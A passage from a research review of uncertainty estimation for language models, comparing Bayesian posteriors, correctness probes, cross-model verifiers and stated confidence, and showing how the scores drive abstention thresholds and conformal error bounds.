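Wilson and colleagues find no statistical difference between the two, but five runs are too few to rule out a modest one. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the full posterior's advantage is −0.01 to 0.05. The saving in time and memory is much clearer. The full posterior also showed no consistent advantage on nine regression datasets and four image classifiers.

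The researchers suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes more from how a network uses its features than from the features themselves, but their experiments support a narrower claim. Both posteriors describe small changes around a single trained network, so they leave out the quite different features that another training run might have learned. Ensembles include such differences, and they gave the best results where Wilson and colleagues could feasibly train them. For a classifier built on an existing model, the last layer is a sensible default, but it may not match an ensemble even though it matches a linearised network.

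The mixture-of-experts study also suggests that the posterior should include the early layers. Qwen1.5-MoE's calibration error on OpenBookQA was 0.135 when Dialameh and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers out of their posterior and 0.066 when they left out the last quarter, compared with 0.058 for the full method. They didn't test a posterior over the last layer alone, and odd patterns in their other tables make this result hard to rely on.

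### Bayesian regressions between layers

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, combine a Bayesian model with labels of right and wrong answers. They predict how each activation changes from one layer to the next, using a Bayesian linear regression on the previous layer's activations. Each regression predicts a Gaussian with variance

xᵀΣx + σ²,

where the first term is the last-layer formula again and the second is the noise that the regression cannot explain.

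The researchers fit one set of regressions to questions that the language model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new question, they calculate how much more probable the activations are under the first set than under the second. A sparse regression then combines these comparisons across layers to predict whether the answer is right. The method is a correctness probe whose inputs come from Bayesian models.

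The training set had 99,842 multiple-choice questions, and the test set had about 14,000 from MMLU. The table gives AUROCs, including that of the best Bayesian version for each model.

| Model | Highest output probability | Probe on plain activations | Best Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
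| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

The Bayesian regressions improved on plain activations by less than 0.001 in every case, well within the variation between runs. The large gain for Qwen3-8B came from reading the activations, not from the Bayesian treatment. With so many training questions, the posterior over the regression weights is probably very narrow, so the Bayesian treatment would add little.

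Dakhmouche and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on the free-text answers of TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. But they used a sparse probe on the activations for that test to save computation, so the result provides no evidence for the Bayesian part of their method.

### From multiple choice to free text

Nearly all language-model results for posteriors come from tasks with a fixed list of answers. Samplawski and colleagues take the model's scores for the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one, which turns the language model into an ordinary classifier. They list the restriction to fixed answers as a limitation of their own work and of Laplace-LoRA and BLoB.

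When a model writes freely, the posterior gives a distribution over the next token, so sampled adapters can disagree about wording even when they would give answers with the same meaning. An operator could have each sampled adapter write its own answer and then group the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, but ten samples would require generating ten full answers.

The uncertainty estimate also depends on what the adapter has learned. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions may mostly teach a model how to choose a letter, while the facts remain in frozen weights, to which the posterior assigns no uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that even separately trained adapters on a shared base lose most of the disagreement that independent models would show. A narrow posterior around a single adapter is unlikely to recover it.

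*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies adapter disagreement to longer text. It treats several adapters on one frozen model as samples from a posterior and calculates how much they disagree at each token. It then averages only the highest 7% of the token scores, because most tokens are easy to predict and including them would hide the few where the adapters disagree. The paper uses this average in a system that keeps training a model while searching for solutions to a problem. Disagreement can be useful there because it marks unexplored options, but a false statement could produce it as well as a promising new idea.

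## Direct comparisons on the same questions

Most results for probes, disagreement and posteriors come from different questions and different models, so we can learn little about which method is best by comparing their scores. Two studies compare activations with disagreement directly, and their findings seem at first to conflict. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that probes detected many errors on which disagreement between samples was useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models predicted how far a model fell short of a stronger one, while a probe often did worse than a constant guess.

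### Errors that survive resampling

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked the same question, though the wording may vary. Tan and colleagues looked for such errors by recording the model's answer when the most probable token was always chosen, then sampling 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning, as judged by the test used in semantic entropy. In one example, the model names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but the same mistake appears on many web pages.

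Which errors count as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Their number dropped steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten. Sampling with more randomness would presumably make the model's answers vary on some of the questions that remained.

Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but not fewer self-consistent ones. On TriviaQA, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters made 1,124 self-consistent errors and 23,560 others. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made 3,819 self-consistent errors and 8,165 others, so the self-consistent share rose from 5% to 32%. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 7% at 3 billion parameters to 29% at 72 billion. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

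Tan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and dataset, they made two collections with equal numbers of errors, one containing only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, and added right answers to both. Their probe was a small non-linear network that read the last token of the answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

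| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probability of "True" when asked | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

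Semantic entropy performs much worse on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because these errors have entropy at or near zero. A correct answer can tie with such an error but can hardly have lower entropy. If all the errors and 80% of the correct answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.40, because ties count as half.

The results for probes are more informative, since the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't involve activations. They may still be somewhat optimistic, because Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for the two types of error, while an operator has to train one probe for all errors. On a collection with only self-consistent errors, a probe could learn that more consistent answers are more often wrong, which would be a bad rule on other data. That shortcut can't explain the whole result, because reversing the semantic entropy scores would give an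 AUROC of at most 0.64.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) suggests why probes do worse on these errors. A model's judgement of an answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so a probe trained to detect correctness may learn to detect the judgement instead. Lu collected cases where the two conflict and found that, when the model was highly confident, probes often scored wrong answers it endorsed above right answers it rejected. In all four models tested, the direction associated with self-judgement carried over from one domain to another, while the direction associated with correctness did not. If models mostly endorse the errors they keep repeating, a probe that tracks self-judgement will tend to score those errors as correct.

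### Reading the answer with a second model

To catch more of these errors, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the finished answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on its activations. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier's probe,

with λ chosen on validation data. The verifier reads the answer in a single pass and doesn't generate any text. Adding it improved the AUROC on self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, including those where the probes had trained on the other dataset.

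The method relies on different models making different mistakes. In an early version of the paper, Tan and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The published version replaces that figure with a table for Qwen2.5-7B, in which the overlap with five other models ranges from 5.4% to 14.2% on TriviaQA and from 13.3% to 28.7% on SciQ. The largest overlap is with Qwen2.5-14B, which is from the same family.

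These percentages are not directly comparable with the much higher 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured, because the two studies count different things. Kim and colleagues considered only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included questions that the verifier got right, and counted an overlap only if the verifier gave the same wrong answer in every sample. If the verifier gave that answer in 14 of 16 samples, it would not count as an overlap, though the verifier would be little help in practice.

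*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude shared some confident errors on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The analysis covered only 46 questions, and some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

### Does the verifier just know the answer?

In most of these tests the verifier was larger than the model it checked, so it may have been able to answer the questions correctly itself. Tan and colleagues tried several verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. The last two columns give the AUROC of the combined score. The λ values and the verifiers' separate scores are for SciQ.

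| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined, SciQ | Combined, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.951 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ on SciQ was 1, so the combined score did not use the original model's activations. One would expect this if the score's performance came from the larger model's knowledge.

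The 3-billion-parameter verifiers probably know less than Qwen2.5-7B overall, yet they raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 on SciQ and by slightly less on TriviaQA, which is evidence that something besides greater knowledge helps too. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these small gains. Averaging two probes can reduce noise even when both read the same model, but Tan and colleagues did not test such a pair. A smaller model can also know particular facts that a larger one has wrong. Most of the improvement from large verifiers probably comes from their greater knowledge, and a smaller part may come from differences between the models.

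Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested the same idea without training a probe. They measure how surprised a verifier is by the T tokens of another model's answer:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_verifier(token)).

A second model, the verifier, can flag a likely error by assigning a low probability to the first model's answer. For example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a score based on the verifier's probability had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. The correlation between the AUROC and how much more accurate the verifier was than the answering model was 0.11, but with about 15 pairs of models, this is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter.

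The second model was less useful on TriviaQA. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to questions that came with a supporting passage, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama's surprise at its own answers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that models of similar size can check each other on tasks like MMLU, but that a stronger verifier helps on open-ended factual questions.

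A probe can also work without the answering model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses only an observer model's activations, averaged over the tokens of the response. It leaves out the tokens of the source passage because they are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses.

### Predicting the distance from a stronger model

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set the methods a different task, which was to predict a model's reducible loss at one point in a text. As in their check on the visible share, they used a stronger model's prediction r in place of the unknown true probabilities. If q₁, …, q_S are the predictions of the ensemble's members, the target is

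distance = (1/S) Σ KL(r ‖ q_s),

which is zero when every member matches the reference. Qwen2.5-72B was the reference for the Qwen pairs, for example, and the other families had references of their own.

They tested entropy, spread (their measure of ensemble disagreement) and a linear probe adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues on 1,280 positions in recent web text. The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true distances).

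A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average distance in the test data scores 0. The table gives the results for the largest models tested in each family.

| Family | Parameters | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4 billion | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.6 billion | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

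An R² of −1.591 means that the probe's squared error was about 2.6 times that of the constant guess. The probe could still have ranked the positions well. Suppose the true distances at three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The order is perfect, but the squared errors add up to 12, compared with 2 for always guessing 2, so R² is −5. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report rank correlations for entropy and spread but not for the probe, so it is unknown how well the probe ranked the positions.

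The probe also had very little training data: 1,152 positions, 32 from each of 36 passages, plus another 384 for choosing the layer and deciding when to stop training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 5,120 activations per layer, so the probe had more weights than training examples. The published settings include early stopping but no penalty on large weights. Entropy and spread needed only a straight-line fit with two parameters, which is hard to overfit. The probe scored worst on the two families with the largest models, as expected if it overfit. The researchers say the comparison depends on this amount of training data.

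The choice of target also helps spread. By the identity that divides loss into visible and invisible parts,

distance = spread + KL(r ‖ pooled prediction).

Spread is therefore one of the two quantities that add up to the distance. It could still predict the distance poorly, since the other quantity could be much larger and unrelated to spread. But being part of the sum gives spread an advantage over entropy and the probe. Those two are also computed from only one member of the ensemble, while the target averages over all of them.

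Entropy beat spread in character-level models of every size tested, up to about 50 million parameters. This may be because much of a very small model's entropy comes from patterns it has not learned. In a larger model, more of the entropy comes from text that is hard for any model to predict, so entropy is a worse guide to what the model could still learn.

### Why the two studies point different ways

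The two studies tested their methods against different targets. Tan and colleagues labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured distance from another model, which may make the same mistakes. If the ensemble members and that other model all expect "aluminium" as the lightest structural metal, both the spread among the members and the distance are close to zero. The spread then counts as a successful prediction of the distance, although the answer is false. The Ravanbakhsh test also covers ordinary web text, where many tokens have nothing to do with whether a fact is true.

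The studies also define disagreement differently. Semantic entropy compares samples from one model, while spread compares separately trained models. Tan and colleagues also got their best results with a second model, so both studies support using one.

The metrics also measure different abilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make R² negative. Srey and colleagues' probes learned to rank answers usefully from a few hundred labelled answers, but using thousands of activations to predict the size of a distance is harder.

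Tan and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to finding false answers to factual questions, and it supports using a probe rather than resampling if labels are available. Spread is better suited to finding text that a model predicts badly but a stronger model would predict well. Neither study tested whether disagreement between several models' answers would find self-consistent errors better than a probe. Hamidieh and colleagues came closest to testing this, but their main comparison was with sampling.

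### Disagreement between copies of one model

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tried replacing an ensemble with two quantized copies of one model, which takes less compute. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which people often do to run small models on their own computers. An 8-bit copy answers a multiple-choice question, and a copy with fewer bits gets the same prompt. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability that the lower-precision copy assigns to the 8-bit copy's answer.

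The extra copy made almost no difference to AUROC. On 4,199 test questions, the score's AUROC for Qwen3-0.6B was 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit copy, which requires no extra computation. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.009 to 0.011. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROCs were 0.766 and 0.767, respectively. Combining the measures of disagreement with the model's own confidence raised the AUROC for Qwen3-0.6B by 0.009 over entropy alone.

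The original model and its rounded copy share all their training, so this result fits Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that shared training removes much of the useful disagreement. The disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy. Rounding the weights to fewer bits was also no better than adding random noise of the same size. At 4 bits, the rounded copy's score had an AUROC of 0.550, compared with 0.531 to 0.649 for three noisy copies. At 3 bits, the rounded copy answered almost at random and disagreed most with the original's confident answers, so the AUROC of one disagreement measure fell to 0.410, which is worse than chance.

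Changing the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Khan and T moved each answer option by one position and asked the 8-bit copy again. The probability it then gave to its original answer had an AUROC of 0.732 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger one. In one case, the smaller model gave a wrong answer about developed countries a probability of 97%. The coarser copy gave it 96%, but the 8-bit copy gave it only 29% after the options moved. This test can show that an answer depends on its position in the list, but has no direct equivalent for free text.

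Reordering the options takes a second full pass, while running the coarser copy involves reading about three quarters as much weight data. If a larger model is available, either pass may be a poor use of computation. In a simulation, Khan and T used the option-order score to send a fifth of the questions to Qwen3-1.7B, and the system got 56.7% right. Using entropy alone, they could send 51% of the questions to the larger model with the same total computation, and accuracy rose to 61.3%.

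### Stated confidence against sampling and probability

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with sampling and with the probability of the answer. It used Llama-3.2-3B on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about a passage (SQuAD), trivia and school maths (GSM8K). The table gives AUROCs.

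| Source of confidence | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated once | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Stated five times, weighted by agreement | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |
| Agreement among five samples | – | 0.758 | 0.793 | – |
| Probability of the answer | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Probability and agreement combined | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |

Asking the model once for its confidence worked poorly. On GSM8K, it stated 98.8% confidence on average, but only 65.1% of its answers were right. Asking five times and combining the results helped on SQuAD and GSM8K, probably because the combined score also measures how often the five answers agree. On those two datasets and on TriviaQA, the probability the model assigned to its answer beat every score based on stated confidence by a clear margin, and it required no extra samples.

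The comparison is less direct than it appears in the table, because the methods did not always score the same answers. On TriviaQA, the model answered 50% of questions correctly when it also had to state its confidence, and 61% in the test of answer probabilities. The number of questions also differed, and only one small model was tested.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* includes probes, which Hobelsberger and colleagues did not, and measures how much activations add to a combination of output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The probe alone did better on the database task than on multiple choice, but the identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors on the database task with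 an AUROC of 0.98, which left little for the activations to add.

### What each method needs

Operators often choose a method based on which parts of the model they can access and what each extra answer costs. The table assumes the model has already written one answer. It leaves out the labels that any method needs for recalibration.

| Method | Labels | Access | Extra models | Extra work per question |
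|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability or entropy | None | Token probabilities | None | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | None | Text | None | A few tokens |
| Semantic entropy | None | Text; token probabilities in the original version | A small model to compare meanings | About 5 to 15 more answers |
| Correctness probe | Hundreds or more right and wrong answers | Activations | None | Almost none |
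| Cross-model probe | Hundreds or more right and wrong answers | Activations of the verifier, and of the answering model if combined | One | One pass over the answer |
| Verifier's surprise | None | Verifier's token probabilities | One | One pass over the answer |
| Disagreement between models' answers | None | Text | Several | One or more answers from each model |
| Ensemble spread | None | Every member's token probabilities, over the same vocabulary | At least one | One pass per extra member |
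| Quantized copy | None | Weights | A coarser copy | One cheaper pass |
| Last-layer posterior | Training examples for the task | Last-layer activations and weights | None | Almost none |
| Bayesian adapter | Training examples for the task | Weights | None | About ten passes |

According to Gorbett and Jana, methods that generate new answers take 10 to 100 times as much computation per question as a single pass over an existing answer. Once trained, probes take the least computation of the methods that use activations, but they may need new labels when the kind of question changes.

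To save computation, Xue and colleagues proposed consulting a second model only when the first model's samples disagree moderately. The results of Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that this rule leaves out the most useful cases, because a second model helps most when the first gives the same answer every time.

A search found no studies that compare last-layer posteriors or Bayesian adapters with correctness probes on free-text answers, though it may have missed relevant work. This is one of the comparisons an operator would most want, and without it there is no good basis for ranking posteriors against probes when a model writes its own answers.

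## Using the estimates to decide when not to answer

An operator can use any of these scores to decide when a model should answer. If confidence is high enough, the model answers, and otherwise it declines or passes the question on. The required confidence depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

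p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c.

This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the system should guess even when it is very unsure.

The rule applies to each answer separately. Suppose a system gives 50 answers that are each 90% likely to be right and 50 that are each 60% likely. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but with a penalty of 3 the first 50 answers earn 30 points and the other 50 lose 30, so the system does no better than one that never answers. An operator who only checks that overall accuracy meets the threshold would miss the loss from the second group.

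### When the confidence is wrong but the ranking is good

The rule requires the true probability of being right, and an overconfident score is higher than that. The table applies a penalty of 3 per wrong answer to the ten hypothetical answers from the start of the report, of which six are right and four are wrong.

| Score | Answers given at a threshold of 0.75 | Points | Best possible threshold | Points |
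|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 6 | 2 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Crowded | 10 | −6 | 0.97 | 6 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | Any above 0.60 | 0 |

With the crowded score, the system answers every question at the theoretical threshold of 0.75 and loses 6 points, because even its wrong answers have 95% confidence. With the same score and a threshold of 0.97, it earns the maximum number of points.

An operator whose scores rank answers well can therefore set a threshold even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. They try each threshold on held-out labelled answers and keep the one that earns the most points. Recalibrating the score and then applying c/(1 + c) achieves much the same, and the operator can reuse the recalibrated score if the penalty changes. Hamidieh and colleagues avoided the problem in their abstention tests by declining a fixed share of the questions, which requires only a ranking. The router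 of Lugoloobi and colleagues used similar arithmetic, with the price of computation in place of the penalty for a mistake.

### Bounding the error rate

Some operators would rather limit the error rate than assign a penalty to each error. They could lower the threshold until the error rate on labelled questions reaches the limit, but the rate on new questions might exceed that limit by chance. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, add a margin to account for this.

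In one simple version, the operator takes n labelled questions and finds the lowest threshold t for which

(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where W(t) is the number of those questions that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most α. With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers.

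The extra 1 counts the new question as one the system gets wrong. If the new question were labelled too, the operator could choose the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 50 of the 1,000 questions wrongly. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the other 999, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being among those answered wrongly is at most 5%. The operator's actual threshold is at least as strict because it allows for the worst case, so the 5% limit holds for it too.

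The argument assumes that the new question is interchangeable with the labelled ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails if users start asking about other topics or if the developer updates the model. For example, probes trained on textbook-style medical questions lost accuracy on questions in other styles. A threshold that met the limit on the textbook questions could then fail to meet it on the others. The operator could not tell this from the calculation, and the only remedy is to keep labelling new samples.

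The bound limits only the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. If the system answers half of the questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, 10% of its answers are wrong. The error rate among the answers given is harder to limit, because it can rise or fall as the threshold changes. With the spread score, it is 0% for the top three answers, 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five. The bound is also an average, so a system can satisfy it while making many more mistakes on rare subjects than on common ones.

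Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, describe a variant by Mohri and Hashimoto that replaces a specific claim with vaguer ones until one satisfies the guarantee. In their own experiments, Phillips and colleagues use the simpler method of tuning the threshold on labelled data, and claim no guarantee.

### Combining entropy with a probe

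Phillips and colleagues tested whether a system abstains better when it uses both semantic entropy and a correctness probe. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B on TriviaQA and two medical datasets, BioASQ and MedicalQA. They split each dataset's 1,000 questions into 700 for training, 150 for setting the threshold and 150 for testing. The probe's input was the activations at the end of the prompt, and they computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. A logistic regression combined the two into one score.

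The researchers used two measures of abstention. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve compares a score's ranking of answers with an ideal ranking, in which the system would decline every wrong answer before declining any right one. Target calibration error is the average gap between the target error rate and the actual error rate on the test questions. The researchers chose a threshold for each target between 5% and 30%. Lower values are better for both measures. The table gives averages over the four models.

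| Score | TriviaQA, excess area | TriviaQA, target error | BioASQ, excess area | BioASQ, target error | MedicalQA, excess area | MedicalQA, target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.245 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.553 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.206 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.103 | 0.061 | 0.186 | 0.215 | 0.236 | 0.491 |
| Probe and answer probability | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.177 | 0.158 | 0.236 | 0.528 |
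| Probe and semantic entropy | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.162 | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.494 |
| Probe and entropy probe | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.179 | 0.235 | 0.498 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves both measures. Their results support this when the probe is added to the answer's probability, but are mixed when it is added to semantic entropy. In that case, it reduced the excess area in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the target calibration error in only 5. Compared with the probe alone, adding semantic entropy reduced the excess area in 11 of the 12, but it requires ten more answers per question. In the table's last row, those answers are replaced by a second probe, which predicts semantic entropy from the prompt's activations. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, this kept most of the improvement in excess area without any sampling.

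How much the probe adds to semantic entropy depends on the model. Qwen3-4B's semantic entropy was near zero on many TriviaQA questions, including many it got wrong, but the probe's scores for these questions still varied. The AUROC was 0.844 for semantic entropy, 0.888 for the probe and 0.910 for the two combined. For Llama-3.2-3B, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.884 for semantic entropy alone to 0.863.

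A well-fitted combination should rarely do worse than one of its parts. This one probably did because the researchers fitted it on the same 700 questions as the probe, which likely led the logistic regression to give the probe too much weight. They mention the overlap but expect its effect to be mild. Fitting the combination on separate questions might improve the results.

The MedicalQA figures need careful reading because the models got only 17% to 23% of those questions right. In some cases no threshold met any of the targets, so the system declined every question. The target calibration error then treats the system as if it had answered them all, so a high value can describe a system that made no mistakes because it answered nothing. The small test sets also add noise. If a system answers 60 of 150 questions, a 5% error limit allows only three errors.

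The probe's practical value is clearest for Ministral-8B on BioASQ, where adding it to the entropy-based scores let the system bring its error rate below 15% without declining to answer almost every question. The system could not do this with the entropy-based scores alone.

### Whether a model acts on its own confidence

In these systems, an operator applies the threshold from outside the model. A model can also decline to answer by itself, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its confidence drives that choice. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

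In the first phase, the model had to choose an option, and it answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it using separate questions. They also showed the model its answer in a new prompt and asked it to state its confidence.

The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-based confidence from the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, which is the threshold for a penalty of about 3.3 points for a wrong answer.

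GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7%. Its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. If that confidence ranked these answers equally well, and the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, keeping the most confident 43% would have given an accuracy of about 94%. An external threshold on the model's probabilities would probably have worked much better than letting the model decide when to abstain.

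In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They built a steering direction from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred answering. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering its activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

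This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers selected the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, so the direction may partly encode a preference for abstaining. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift by the same gap. When the model picks its most probable option, the gap nearly determines whether it abstains, so the analysis could hardly have produced a different result. Steering also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% when Gemma abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least.

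In the last phase, the models were prompted to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it declined. But it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the phases without steering on Gemma, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. In all four models, token-based confidence and stated confidence each predicted abstention when the analysis controlled for the other. The two measures were weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and stated confidence was the poorer predictor of whether the answer was right. These results therefore explain what leads a model to abstain, but they do not show that stated confidence makes abstention more accurate. In Gemma, a probe could read both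 kinds of confidence from the activations just before the answer, but a probe for correctness at the same point reached an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence.

### Models that ignore the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict this. Its test, RiskEval, gives a model the scoring rule from the start of this section, with a penalty of up to 100 points. The model must state its confidence and either answer the question or write "ABSTAIN". Ten models took the test on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, and on GPQA and GSM8K.

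With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The models still answered almost everything, however high the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. The table gives results on HLE for five of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + c, which makes them comparable across penalties.

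| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the score of all ten models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a useful confidence signal but do not act on it. Poor calibration is the other half of the explanation. Even with the rule, every model scored below zero on HLE, while a model that declined every question would score exactly zero. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because its confidence was so low that the rule made it decline nearly everything. The models' calibration errors on HLE were between 0.47 and 0.85, so their stated confidence made the rule ineffective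 in the same way as the crowded score does. The researchers did not try recalibrating the stated confidence or choosing a threshold on labelled answers. On GPQA, where stated confidence was more accurate, nine of the ten models had positive scores with the rule, averaged over all penalties.

The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicts which questions it declines, and Wang and colleagues found that the number it declines does not rise with the penalty for wrong answers. A model that declines whenever its confidence falls below a fixed internal threshold would show both results.

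The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention as a numbered option, and in the last phase they stated the confidence threshold itself, so the models did not have to calculate that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. Their choice of models and prompts also favoured abstention. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, and they tried 20 rewordings of the prompt before Gemma responded reliably to thresholds.

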